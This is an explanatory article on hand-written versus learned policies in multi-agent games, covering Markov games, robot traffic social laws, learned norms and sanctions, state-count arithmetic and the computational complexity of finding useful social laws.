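# Hand-specified and learned agent policies in large multi-agent games

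## Policies, players and norms: what is being compared

In artificial intelligence and game theory, an agent's policy is a mapping from the situations it can meet to the actions it takes there, or to probabilities of those actions. A policy is hand-specified if people write it themselves, and learned if a training procedure sets its parameters from experience or data. A common argument for learning is that nobody can write down what to do in every situation once a game has many situations and many players. Part of that argument is simple arithmetic, but how widely it applies depends on what "writing by hand" means, and engineers and theorists have meant at least three things by it.

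### A warehouse floor as a Markov game

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) includes a simulated warehouse where a few robots fetch shelves on a grid of squares, 11 by 11 in the smallest version. The state is the full description of the game at one moment: where every robot is, which way it faces and what it carries, where the shelves are, and which of them are requested. A robot's observation, the part of the state it perceives, covers only the three-by-three block of squares around it and the list of requests. Each robot has four actions (turn left, turn right, drive forward, load or unload), and the simulator gives a reward only when a robot delivers a requested shelf. The joint action is the combination of all the robots' actions in one step, so two robots have 4 × 4 = 16 possible joint actions.

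Together these pieces make up a Markov game, which is played over many steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and joint action (one action per player), and a reward function for each player that depends on the state and joint action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and joint action, earlier steps don't affect the rewards or the chances of each next state. Each player tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are its rewards at each step and γ, a discount factor below 1, gives earlier rewards more weight. The model comes from game theory. Littman brought it into machine learning in 1994 with *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*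 (2025) still uses essentially the same definition.

Other players change what a good policy looks like. An agent alone in its environment always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action every time it meets the same state. Littman used a toy soccer game, with two players on a four-by-five grid, to show that this is no longer true once there is an opponent. A defender can perfectly counter any fixed choice by the attacker, just as playing paper beats someone who always plays rock, so the attacker has to randomise. More generally, how well a policy does depends on the policies it meets, whether it is hand-specified or learned. Littman therefore had to choose a standard, performance against the worst possible opponent, before he could call any policy optimal.

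### Three ways to write behaviour by hand

The most literal way to write down a policy is a lookup table with one entry for each state or observation. Littman's soccer game is small enough for a patient person to fill in the table by hand. Its two players occupy different squares of a 20-square board and either can have the ball, which gives 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states.

Designers rarely choose an action for each state separately. They usually write a rule-based policy, which is a program or set of general rules, each covering many states. Littman wrote one as a test opponent for his learners, with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and it won 99.5% of its games against a player that moved at random. In the warehouse, the rule "drive towards the nearest requested shelf, and wait while the square ahead is occupied" gives an action in a vast number of states its author never pictured. It is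 still a bad rule, because two robots that meet head-on will wait forever. A policy can therefore cover every state without choosing good actions in all of them. The number of states is by itself a problem only for a designer who has to choose an action for each one separately.

A social law specifies less than a full policy. It is a set of restrictions, fixed in advance, on which actions agents may take in which states, and it leaves the rest to each agent's own planning. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) defines each restriction as an action paired with a condition on the states in which that action is forbidden. Its opening example, "Keep to the right of the path", rules out head-on collisions without specifying where any robot should go. The paper's formal model does contain a full mapping from states to actions, called a legal plan, but the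 agent's planner has to produce it, not the law's designer.

The hard part is deciding how much to constrain. A stricter law makes the other robots more predictable but leaves each robot fewer ways to reach its own destination. Laws range from one that permits everything to one that allows only a single action in each state, which is itself a complete policy. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robot traffic laws include one that dictates every move and another that leaves robots room to plan a route. So a proof that a full table would be impossibly long is an argument against using the table, but not yet against using a program or a law.

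### What the designer of a learned policy still supplies

In a learned policy, training sets the entries or parameters. Littman's algorithm is a small example. For every state and every pair of moves by the agent and its opponent, it estimates the expected discounted reward. After each move, it replaces the old estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the new state. It then recalculates the action probabilities for the state it has just left, choosing those that give the highest expected value against the opponent's most damaging move. Littman ran this for a million steps.

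The result was still a lookup table. "Learned" describes where the entries came from, not how a computer stores them, so both learned and hand-written policies can be long tables or compact formulas. Learned policies also did not always beat hand-written ones. Littman trained two policies with this algorithm and two with ordinary Q-learning, an older method that ignores what the opponent might do. Against his hand-written player, the first two won 48% and 54% of their games, and the Q-learning policies won 26% and 76%. Littman attributed the 76% to luck, because that policy had happened to learn a defence that was perfect against this one opponent. Neither Q-learning policy won a game against new challengers that he trained specifically to beat them.

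A great deal of hand-written material also sits around any learned policy. Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, trained policies for vehicles and pickers in simulated warehouses, many of them as employees of Dematic, a firm that sells warehouse automation. They motivate the work by the engineering effort that the industry's hand-made heuristics demand each time the layout, the workforce or the pattern of orders changes, and they report higher pick rates (items retrieved per hour, roughly) than several such heuristics. But the list of what they supplied themselves is long:

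- a simulator of the warehouse and a reward function for each type of worker;
- a division of the floor into zones, with a "manager" policy that assigns each worker to one;
- masks that remove plainly poor choices, such as sending a vehicle to a shelf that its current order doesn't need;
- a conventional path-finding program that does all the driving.

Training settled who should go to which shelf, and ordinary software handled everything below that level. The masks also had a drawback, acknowledged in the paper. They prevented a picker from moving ahead of time to wait for a vehicle, so the learner could never try that option. The masks are hand-written restrictions on actions, much like social laws, inside a system that counts as learned. In practice, designers often have to choose which parts of the behaviour to write by hand and which to train.

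### What makes a setting normative

A norm is a shared standard that marks some behaviour in a group as forbidden or required, and it needs a means of enforcement. Robots that avoid each other because collisions waste time are coordinating, but this alone does not amount to a norm. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) separate the standard from its enforcement. The standard classifies acts as acceptable or punishable, and any member of the community can be expected to share that classification. They argue that enforcement requires no central authority.

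Their model has two buyers and a seller who may cheat. The buyers can deter the seller only if both refuse to trade for a period. They privately disagree about what counts as cheating, so they need a public classification to coordinate the boycott. A buyer will give up trade to join in only if that classification agrees often enough with the buyer's own view. The boycott is a sanction, meaning a penalty that one agent imposes on another for breaking a norm. A penalty that a warehouse simulator deducts for a collision is not a sanction, because no other agent imposes it. Shoham and Tennenholtz include no sanctions in their social laws either. They assume that every agent obeys, and list what happens when some don't among their open problems.

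Experimenters can supply either component of a norm and leave agents to learn the other. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) builds the classification into a berry-foraging game, where other agents see offenders change colour, and leaves the agents to learn both to punish and to comply. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) does roughly the reverse. No act in its games is wrong from the outset. Each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The training data is a public record of every occasion when one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. The designers supplied the motive by giving an agent a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval and a deduction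 for punishing when it doesn't. They also fixed beforehand which events count as sanctions. The statement that a simulated society "learned its norms" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which component the society learned.

### Where the contrast comes from

Shoham and Tennenholtz submitted their article in January 1992 and credit the underlying idea to earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz. They rejected two extremes. In one, a single programmer writes the behaviour of every robot and must anticipate every interaction. In the other, everyone programs freely and the robots resolve conflicts as they arise, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller, which could mean negotiating at every step. They had three objections to the single programmer. At Stanford, where they worked, a project planned to fill a building with about a hundred robots, each programmed by a different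 member of the department. No one person would control them all, and robots would come and go. These two objections would hold even if the state space were tiny. The third, that the programmer would have to work through the interactions among all the separate programs, is about scale. They closed by asking whether agents could converge on a social law through trial and error where designers cannot compute one in advance.

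The other origin is the study of human culture. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a summary of their research for DeepMind, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) object to models built on a payoff matrix, the table that lists what each player gets for each combination of choices. Filling in the matrix requires knowing or assuming how individual choices combine into incentives, and nobody knows this for fisheries or forests. They instead propose multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared simulator. The same group also objected to idealised agents. In earlier models "punish" is a single move that always succeeds, whereas an agent in their foraging game must learn to see the offender, get within range and aim.

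That is an argument against hand-written payoffs and idealised actions. It does not compare hand-written policies with learned ones, so it does not show that rule-based policies fail in large games. The researcher still writes the simulator's rules, such as what happens when an agent steps on a berry, and the strategic incentives follow from many such details.

### What grows, and for whom

A larger game can require more decisions from a designer, more computing time from a search algorithm, or more experience from a learner. A designer who writes a lookup table has more decisions to write down with every added state, while one who writes a rule-based policy has more only when the policy needs to draw more distinctions. A search algorithm receives a description of the game and needs computing time to find a good law or joint policy. A learner's experience is the number of steps it must play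 before its policy is any good. A game can be easy by one of these measures and hard by another. For example, the rule "keep right" is as short for a thousand robots as for two, but a short rule may be very hard to find.

Adding players also increases the computation required. Krnjaic and colleagues rule out a single decision-maker for the whole warehouse because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of workers. This growth affects only a decision-maker that has to compare combinations of actions. A robot with its own policy still chooses among four actions, however many workers there are. Adding agents also doesn't always increase the number of joint actions. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out that if a system has a thousand controls with k settings each, dividing them among more agents leaves the total at k¹⁰⁰⁰.

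The evidence is of very different kinds. A counting argument gives the exact size of a table but does not show whether a shorter program would do as well. Complexity proofs concern the worst case in a class of problems, so a particular warehouse may be easy. Where they do apply, they limit training procedures as much as any other algorithm. Theorems about learning establish how much experience is enough, usually assuming that a good policy exists among the formulas the learner can represent. Experiments with simulated societies can isolate the effect of one added rule, but they cannot rank learning against hand-writing when every agent in every condition is a learner, as in the foraging game. Tournaments and driving benchmarks do rank the two, but they compare particular programs with different developers, budgets and opponents. Driving results also depend heavily on whether the evaluation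 is closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what it meets next.

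## How many decisions a full table holds, and when a short rule can replace it

The length of a lookup table depends on how many states the game has. If each of N players can stand on any of k squares, there are k^N possible arrangements, or position states, so each extra player multiplies the total by k. The number of joint actions is the product of the players' action counts, which is |A|^N if all players have the same |A| actions. The number of deterministic policies grows even faster, because a policy picks one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, giving one player |A|^|S| possible policies.

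Two agents on a two-by-two grid, each able to move north, south, east or west, have 4² = 16 position states (including those where both stand on one square) and 4 × 4 = 16 joint actions. A deterministic policy for one agent is a table with 16 entries, one action for each state. There are 4¹⁶ possible tables, about 4.3 billion, which matters to anyone searching through all of them, but a designer only has to write one.

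### The count for a published foraging game

The berry-foraging game of Köster and colleagues is much larger, though still small compared with a real warehouse or road. Its grid has 396 squares (33 by 12). The standard version has eight players, and the team also tested groups of six to ten. Each player has seven basic actions: four moves, two rotations and a beam that punishes whoever it hits. The totals below come from multiplying these figures and are not given in the paper.

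| Players | Position states | Position states if players are interchangeable | Joint actions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10¹² | 117,649 |
| 8 | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 million |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 282 million |

Treating the players as interchangeable means that swapping two of them does not produce a new state. With eight players, this divides the count by 8! = 40,320 and leaves some 10¹⁶ states. A designer writing one entry a second would need about 475 million years to fill the table. A player's own table is larger because it has to show which of the eight is that player. Only the other seven are then interchangeable, and about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ entries remain.

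The counts so far cover only positions. Each player also faces one of four directions, may be marked as a taboo-breaker, and may have eaten a poisonous berry in the last hundred steps that has not yet taken effect. These details multiply the eight-player count by 4⁸, 2⁸ and roughly 100⁸, which brings it to about 10⁴⁴, not including the berries on the ground.

A table written for observations instead of states is still very large. A player sees a 15-by-15 window centred on itself, and there are about 5 × 10¹² ways for up to seven identical-looking players to appear in a window that size. Because a single observation leaves out everything beyond the window, a good policy may also have to take earlier observations into account, and the table then needs an entry for each sequence of them. The table can also grow if the policy changes over time. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of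 planning under uncertainty, gives the size as |S| entries for a policy that stays the same throughout and T × |S| for one that may change at each of T steps. A foraging episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the second kind of policy would need 1,000 times as many entries as the first.

This table has too many entries for any team to fill in one by one, but that doesn't prove that every short rule would fail too.

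### How sixteen entries shrink to one word

A rule can be much shorter than the table it replaces, as an example on a two-by-two grid shows. In *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026) put a blue agent in the north-west corner and a red one in the south-east. Each earns a reward of 1 for reaching the corner where the other started. If they land on the same square, both stay stuck there and earn nothing. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself more than 0, because it has to allow for the worst the other might do. Under a law that permits only clockwise moves, blue goes east and then south, red goes west and then north, and both collect their reward.

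The law shortens the table in two steps. First, it makes an agent's move depend only on its own square, which cuts 16 entries to four. Second, it describes all four moves with the word "clockwise". On the foraging grid, the first step would cut 6.0 × 10²⁰ entries to 396, but it would produce a poor forager, because a player that ignores the others cannot aim at them. An agent can safely ignore the other agent on the small grid only because the law fixes what that agent does.

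Many entries also don't matter. If both agents start in their corners and obey, only four of the 16 position states occur. Blue's trip then depends on two entries in its table, "east" at the start and "south" one step later. The other 14 could hold any action, so at least 4¹⁴ of the possible tables, or one in sixteen, get blue to its goal.

Nearly all possible tables have no pattern that a short rule could capture. A table of sixteen entries with four options each holds 32 bits of information, so there are about 4.3 billion such tables. Any given language has fewer than 2²² descriptions shorter than 22 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these tables can have one. The proportion is far smaller for larger tables. However, a designer can use any table that works, and one of those may be very regular.

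Whether a policy is regular enough for a short rule to replace its table depends on the game. Much of the research on this concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are Markov games with a single player. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes policies stored as decision trees, which branch on a series of tests of the state and give an action at the end of each branch. A decision list is similar, but it is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits the state determines the action. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller, 2013) starts from an estimate of each state's value that is a sum of small terms, each depending on only a few features of the state. Under restrictions the paper describes as reasonable, the policy that follows from such an estimate can be written as a compact decision list.

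*Optimistic Initialization and Greediness Lead to Polynomial Time Learning in Factored MDPs* (2009) notes that a decision tree can itself grow exponentially, and that a policy based on approximate values has at best a bound on its error, which depends on how well the terms were chosen. A neural network is another compact form, whose parameters are set by training. None of these forms is guaranteed to be short for every problem, so the case for hand-written rules needs examples of large problems in which a short rule provably works.

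### Traffic laws for many robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz place m robots on an n by n grid, with n even. In each time unit, a robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. Robots receive new destinations at random times. The first move after a stop takes c times as much time and energy as other moves. A traffic law has to prevent collisions while still letting every robot reach any square.

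Traffic Law 1 sends all the robots round one fixed circuit. They move left along even-numbered rows and right along odd-numbered ones as they work down the grid, then return up the rightmost column. All the robots advance one square at the same time, so no two can meet. To reach the square just behind it, a robot has to go round the whole grid. For n = 2 the circuit is a counter-clockwise loop, which Fernandez and colleagues mention as an equally good alternative to their clockwise one.

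To do better, the robots need either to detect each other or to follow a cleverer circuit. Traffic Law 2 relies on robots detecting each other one square away, including diagonally. The obvious ways to use that ability work badly. If robots took turns, with one moving per time slot, a trip would take about m times as long, and a stationary robot might block the way. A rule such as "give way to the right" soon produces deadlocks, because if four robots reach a crossing together, each waits for the next.

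Law 2 divides the floor with a coarse grid of one-way lanes. Horizontal lanes alternate between right and left, and vertical lanes between down and up, with blocks of 2m by 2m squares between them. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first, and a robot in a vertical lane has priority in a tie. Each robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it leaves the lanes for the block that contains its destination. The law is stricter inside the block. The robot follows the lowest row to the far end, waits there long enough for the others to finish, crosses to the opposite corner by any shortest path it chooses, and leaves by a set route. Shoham and Tennenholtz admit that this part looks strange but say that their results depend on it.

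Traffic Law 5 applies the same idea to the whole floor and removes the waiting. Each robot goes from the bottom row, near the right-hand corner, to the top left corner by any shortest path, so it moves only up or left. It then returns along the top row and down the right-hand edge, and starts another lap.

| Law | Number of robots, m | What a robot must detect | Guaranteed time for a trip that takes t steps alone | Example: n = 10,000 and t = 10,000 |
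|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below n, and may grow in proportion to it | no other robots | of the order of n² | up to about 100 million |
| 2 | at most of the order of √n | robots one square away | about t + 2n | about 30,000 |
| 5 | below n, and may grow in proportion to it | no other robots | 4n | 40,000 |

The example in the last column is again plain arithmetic, and it makes Law 2 look better than it would on a shorter trip. On a trip of only 100 squares, Law 2's guarantee is still about 20,000 steps, because the wait inside the block does not shrink with the journey. Law 2 does better on energy, because a waiting robot can switch off, so a long trip uses hardly more energy than it would on an empty floor. Under Law 5, a robot with several errands has to complete its lap before reaching the next one if that errand lies below it or to its right.

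Law 2 runs to eight clauses, and the other two laws are shorter. None gets longer when the grid grows or more robots arrive, because n and m enter only as numbers in the text. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, make this more precise. They sort a robot's states into groups, with two states in the same group if the law permits exactly the same actions in both, and they count one law as simpler than another if it needs coarser groups. Their close relative of Law 5 needs five groups on any even-sized square grid:

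- right, along the bottom row;
- down, on the left-hand edge;
- left, along the top row;
- up, in the bottom right corner and the column next to the left-hand edge;
- up or left, everywhere else.

The law handles up to 4(n – 1) robots on an n by n grid. They all start on the border, and none needs to detect another. A 100 by 100 grid allows 396 robots, which together have 10,000³⁹⁶ = 10¹⁵⁸⁴ position states.

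There are too many states to check one at a time, so the proof uses each robot's distance from the bottom right corner. Every legal move in the interior increases that distance by exactly one step. If two robots collide there, they are the same distance from the corner, and tracing their moves back shows that they were at equal distances at every earlier step too. They must therefore have stood on the same square of the right-hand edge at the same moment, which means they had already collided. Since no two robots start on the same square, a first collision cannot happen. The argument is equally short for four robots and for 396. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also show that the law would fail if any two of the five groups were merged or any of its restrictions were lifted.

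But a shorter rule can leave the robots less freedom. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also study vehicles on a ring of stations. The law "always move clockwise" puts every state into one group and needs no sensors. A more permissive law lets a vehicle stop if the station behind it is free, and reverse if the two stations behind it are free. This law needs three groups, and each vehicle has to sense whether each of those two stations is free. They prove that no law for the ring is both as simple and as permissive as possible.

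### Adding chance and rewards

In these proofs, the robots' moves always succeed, and each robot either reaches its destination or doesn't. Fernandez and colleagues extend social laws to Markov games, where moves can fail and rewards vary in size. Each agent plans in a single-agent projection of the game, an MDP in which every other agent follows a fixed default policy, usually doing nothing. The agent therefore compares only its own actions. In a game the size of the eight-player foraging game, it would compare seven actions at each step instead of 5.8 million combinations.

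Planning alone can be disastrous if the other agents do move. Alpha-robustness measures how much reward an agent can lose by doing so. Let E be the expected discounted reward an agent would get from its best policy in its own projection. The environment is α-robust if every agent still gets at least α × E when all of them carry out such policies together. If α = 1, no agent loses any of E by planning alone, and if α = 0.9, each loses at most a tenth of it. The definition assumes positive rewards.

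To calculate α, the method first finds every optimal action for each agent in its projection, in every state. It then assumes that a single controller picks among those actions for all the agents at once, to reduce one agent's reward as much as possible. The reward that this agent still gets is F, and the smallest ratio F/E over all the agents is the highest α that holds for the environment.

The experiments use two agents on grids two squares wide and of varying length. In one experiment, the agents swap corners, as in the two-by-two example. They start outside the grid so that an idle agent does not block the other's route. Each can change rows at any point without lengthening its trip, but some combinations of these equally good routes cause a collision, so α is low. A law that permits only clockwise movement, with the change of row at the far end, raises α to 1 as long as every move succeeds.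 When moves sometimes fail, no scenario keeps α at 1.

A law with a high α may still not be worth having, so the figure to compare is α × E, what an agent can count on under each law. In a second set of experiments, a fast move costs 1 but may slip, while a slow move costs 2 and never slips. Requiring slow moves everywhere restores α = 1 where the agents keep to their own lanes or obey the clockwise law, but it doubles the cost of each move. For two agents passing in opposite lanes, the extra safety outweighed the added cost when fast moves failed 20% or 40% of the time. For corner swaps under the clockwise law, it did so on short grids but not on longer ones.

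Verifying a short law by calculation still means working through every state of the full game, although the projection reduces the number of actions to compare. This is easy for two agents on a narrow strip, but eight players on the foraging grid would require at least 6.0 × 10²⁰ states. At scale, a short law is therefore much more useful if it comes with a general argument, like the one about distance from the corner, than if someone has to test it state by state.

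### What a short law takes for granted

Defenders of learned policies can object that these examples are unusually tidy, since the laws do require the designer to know what each action will do. Law 5 also depends on exact timing. If one robot stalls for a single step, the robot behind it catches up, and since neither detects the other, they can collide. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz add that a robot with a faulty sensor may misjudge its state and break the law by accident, and the guarantee then no longer holds. They compare this with overtaking at night, when a driver who can't reliably see oncoming cars is safer under a cruder rule that forbids overtaking altogether. Fernandez and colleagues allow for chance, but they too assume that the designer knows the probabilities.

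This limit depends mostly on what the designer knows and little on the number of states. In the foraging game, a designer can write the taboo in one line but must know which of the 24 berry colours is poisonous, even if the grid has only four squares.

Useful laws don't require a perfectly regular grid. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that produces useful laws for grid-like floors with obstacles in arbitrary places. The floor only has to be 2-connected, which means that blocking any one location never cuts the rest in two. People write the algorithm, which then produces the law for each map. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe another kind of structure that shortens laws. A robot's state often splits into parts, such as its location, its orientation and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect any one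 part, so a traffic rule can ignore the arm. Without helpful structure, a good law may still exist, but finding one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Obedience is the hardest condition to drop, because one robot driving the wrong way round Law 1's circuit is enough to cause a crash. Alpha-robustness also requires every agent to follow an optimal policy for its own projection. Fernandez and colleagues say their definitions extend easily to agents that plan slightly less than optimally, but those agents would still have to obey the law.

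Agents with different owners may have reasons to break a law that robots with a single owner may well obey. As *stable social laws* (2022) explains, a joint strategy in game theory is unstable, and so unsatisfactory as a design, if some agent has a rational incentive to depart from it. The clockwise law on the two-by-two grid passes this test because both agents already take a shortest route to their reward. Law 1 does not obviously pass, because a robot that wants the square behind it could avoid almost a full tour of the grid by turning round, and might get away with it on a sparsely filled floor. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz suggest that less restrictive laws may be easier to enforce for this reason. Fernandez and colleagues also cite earlier work by Wooldridge on k-robustness, which measures whether a system of rules still functions when a given number of agents break them.

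## How hard it is to search for a good rule or joint policy

A short rule may still be hard to find, and so may a good joint policy. The crudest way to look for a good joint policy is brute-force lookahead. A program lists every joint action available now, works out the state each one leads to, and repeats this from each of those states. The eight-player foraging game has 7⁸ = 5,764,801 joint actions per step, so three steps have 7²⁴, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰, branches. At a billion branches a second, the program would take about 6,000 years to search those three steps, and an episode has 1,000.

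Most of that work is repetition. A player can reach at most 25 squares in three steps, so all these branches end in at most 25⁸ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹¹ arrangements of the eight players, about a billion times fewer than the number of branches. Dynamic programming, a standard family of planning methods, avoids the repetition by computing the value of each state once and storing it. The number of branches therefore shows only that searching branch by branch is hopeless. To show that a problem is hard in itself, theorists have to rule out every method, including those nobody has invented yet.

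### What a hardness result rules out

Complexity theory describes how computing time grows with the length of the input, n. Time is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time.

| Label | Problems it describes | Is there a method that is fast on every input? |
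|---|---|---|
| NP-complete | The hardest yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly | Nobody knows one, and most researchers believe there is none |
| FP^NP-complete | The hardest problems, often of the form "find the best solution", that a fast program could solve if it got free answers to NP questions | Only if NP-complete problems have one too |
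| PPAD-hard | Problems at least as hard as a family of searches in which a solution always exists, for instance at the end of a path through an exponentially large graph | Nobody knows one, and most researchers doubt there is one |
| PSPACE-complete | The hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory | Nobody knows one, and most researchers believe there is none |
| EXPTIME-complete | The hardest problems that a program can solve in exponential time | No, and this is a theorem |
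| NEXP-complete | Like NP-complete problems, except that the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long | No, and this is a theorem. Known methods can take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ |

Theorists show that a problem is hard by using a reduction, a procedure that quickly rewrites any instance of problem A as an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then solve A quickly too, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

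All of these are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast on every input, or make one very unlikely, but a method could still be fast on nearly every input that comes up in practice. They also describe how the computation needed grows as inputs get larger without limit, so they don't apply to a single game of fixed size. For example, they don't rule out a short program that plays perfect chess on the standard board.

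### The Useful Social Law Problem

Shoham and Tennenholtz formulate the search for a law within this framework. The designer chooses focal states, which are those an agent may have to start from or reach, such as the loading bays of a warehouse. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. The Useful Social Law Problem is to find such a law, or to report that none exists.

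The input lists one agent's states and actions, because all the agents have the same ones. For each action and set of restrictions, it also lists the states that might come next. Other agents appear only as uncertainty about which of these states will follow. Without traffic rules, a left turn at a junction may succeed or end in a collision, and a good rule removes the collision from the list. The length of the input depends on n, the number of states one agent can be in.

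A program can check a proposed law quickly by deleting the forbidden actions and testing whether each focal state is still reachable from the others, so the problem is in NP. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that it is also as hard as any problem in NP by translating 3-SAT into it. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Theorists have known since the early 1970s that 3-SAT is NP-complete.

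Take an instance with two clauses, (x or y or not-z) and (not-x or y or z). The translation produces a very small system:

- It has three states. Moving from state 1 to state 2 stands for satisfying the clause (x or y or not-z), and moving from state 2 to state 3 stands for satisfying (not-x or y or z).
- There is an action for each literal and its opposite, named x, not-x, y, not-y, z and not-z. In state 1 the agent can try x, y or not-z, and in state 2 it can try not-x, y or z.
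- Each of these actions moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the opposite action. Action x, for example, works only under a law that forbids not-x.
- One more action always takes the agent back to state 1.
- The focal states are 1 and 3.

Suppose the law forbids not-x, y and not-z, which stands for the assignment "x true, y false, z true". In state 1, action x works because the law forbids not-x. In state 2, action z works because the law forbids not-z. The agent reaches state 3 and can always return, so the law is useful. A law that forbids not-x, y and z stands for "x true, y false, z false". Under this law, the agent reaches state 2 and gets stuck there, because all three actions that lead onward are forbidden. That assignment also makes the clause (not-x or y or z) false.

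A law gains nothing by forbidding both x and not-x, since the agent may then use neither, or by permitting both, since neither then has any effect. A useful law therefore assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause is satisfied, and every such assignment gives a useful law. A fast method for finding useful laws would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every problem in NP.

Six of the eight possible assignments work in this example, so a simple search is enough. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, but the system has only one more state than there are clauses, perhaps a few hundred. The search can therefore be hard even without an enormous state space, and the proof doesn't depend on the number of agents. The problem is hard because a restriction can help in one state and do harm in another. For example, forbidding not-x may help in state 1, while forbidding x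 may help in state 2.

### When the search for a law becomes manageable

Limiting the number of moves in each state does not help by itself. Shoham and Tennenholtz consider systems in which at most about log n transitions can change any given state, and the problem stays NP-complete. The translation from 3-SAT already has this property, since each of its states offers only a few moves. The problem becomes polynomial if three more conditions hold:

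- the number of focal states stays below a fixed constant;
- a useful law must leave, between any two focal states, a legal plan that passes through the same states every time, so that nothing the other agents do can divert it;
- that plan must take at most about log n / log log n steps.

If any one of the three fails and no other restriction replaces it, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit on plan length, log n / log log n, comes from counting paths. With log n possible moves at each step, the number of paths of that length is (log n)^(log n / log log n), which is exactly n. A program can therefore list every short path between two focal states, along with the actions each path uses and the restrictions it needs. It then tries every way of picking one path for each pair of focal states, and keeps a combination in which no path uses an action that another path requires the law to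 forbid.

Polynomial time can still be impractically long here. Four focal states make 12 ordered pairs, and with n paths for each pair, the plain version of the method tries up to n¹² combinations, or 10³⁶ for an agent with 1,000 states. The plans must also be very short. For a million states, log n / log log n is less than five. The theorem allows any constant multiple of that, but a robot crossing a 1,000 by 1,000 warehouse floor needs hundreds of steps. The robot may also have to reach any of the million squares, which makes every square a focal state. The robot traffic laws described earlier are for a setting that breaks two of the three conditions, but people found good laws for it by exploiting the regularity of the grid.

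Modular agents are the other manageable case. An agent is modular if its state consists of about log n components, each with a fixed number of possible values, and if only a fixed number of laws affect how any one component changes. The number of candidate laws is then polynomial in n, so a program can test them all.

But n is the number of states, and a designer usually thinks in components. Twenty on/off components make about a million states, and 60 make about 10¹⁸, so a method that is polynomial in the number of states is exponential in the number of components. Shoham and Tennenholtz's results, both hard and easy, assume that someone has already listed every state an agent can be in. For an agent with many components, that list is as unmanageable as the lookup table the law was supposed to replace.

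### Richer questions about norms

In 2007, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge restated the problem with the designer's objective written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for describing what groups of agents can bring about. An ATL formula might state that agent 1 can always eventually get hold of a shared storage device, whatever agent 2 does. According to the summary in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021), deciding whether some law achieves an arbitrary ATL objective is NP-complete. It takes only polynomial time if the objective is a plain combination of facts, with no reference to time or ability. By this measure, the problem is no harder than the original, even though ATL is a much richer language.

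A designer who already has a useful law may want to remove its needless restrictions. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law minimal if no other useful law consists of only some of its restrictions. Relaxing a given law until it is minimal is NP-hard, and their proof links the task to planning with incomplete information. They also found that designing simple laws, in their sense of requiring little of the agents' sensors, is hard in general. They describe narrower settings in which each task can be done efficiently.

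Norms become much harder to find if they can have a memory. A static norm forbids the same joint actions whenever a given state comes up. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that this may not be enough, using a producer who makes one item at a time and two customers who both keep requesting it. If the norm forbids serving one of the customers when both ask, that customer never gets anything. If it forbids neither, the producer could serve the same customer forever. A norm with a memory of whose turn it is guarantees that both get served.

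Huang and colleagues ask whether any norm of this kind achieves an objective such as "every request is eventually met, however events unfold". They prove that deciding this is EXPTIME-complete in the number of states and the length of the objective. In the worst case the norm needs an exponential number of memory settings, so it may be too long to write down, unlike a solution to the Useful Social Law Problem. Each state also describes the whole system, not just one agent, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

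They also consider a newcomer who has to work out the norms by taking part. Checking whether the newcomer will succeed however it behaves takes polynomial time, but checking whether it could succeed by choosing its moves cleverly is PSPACE-complete.

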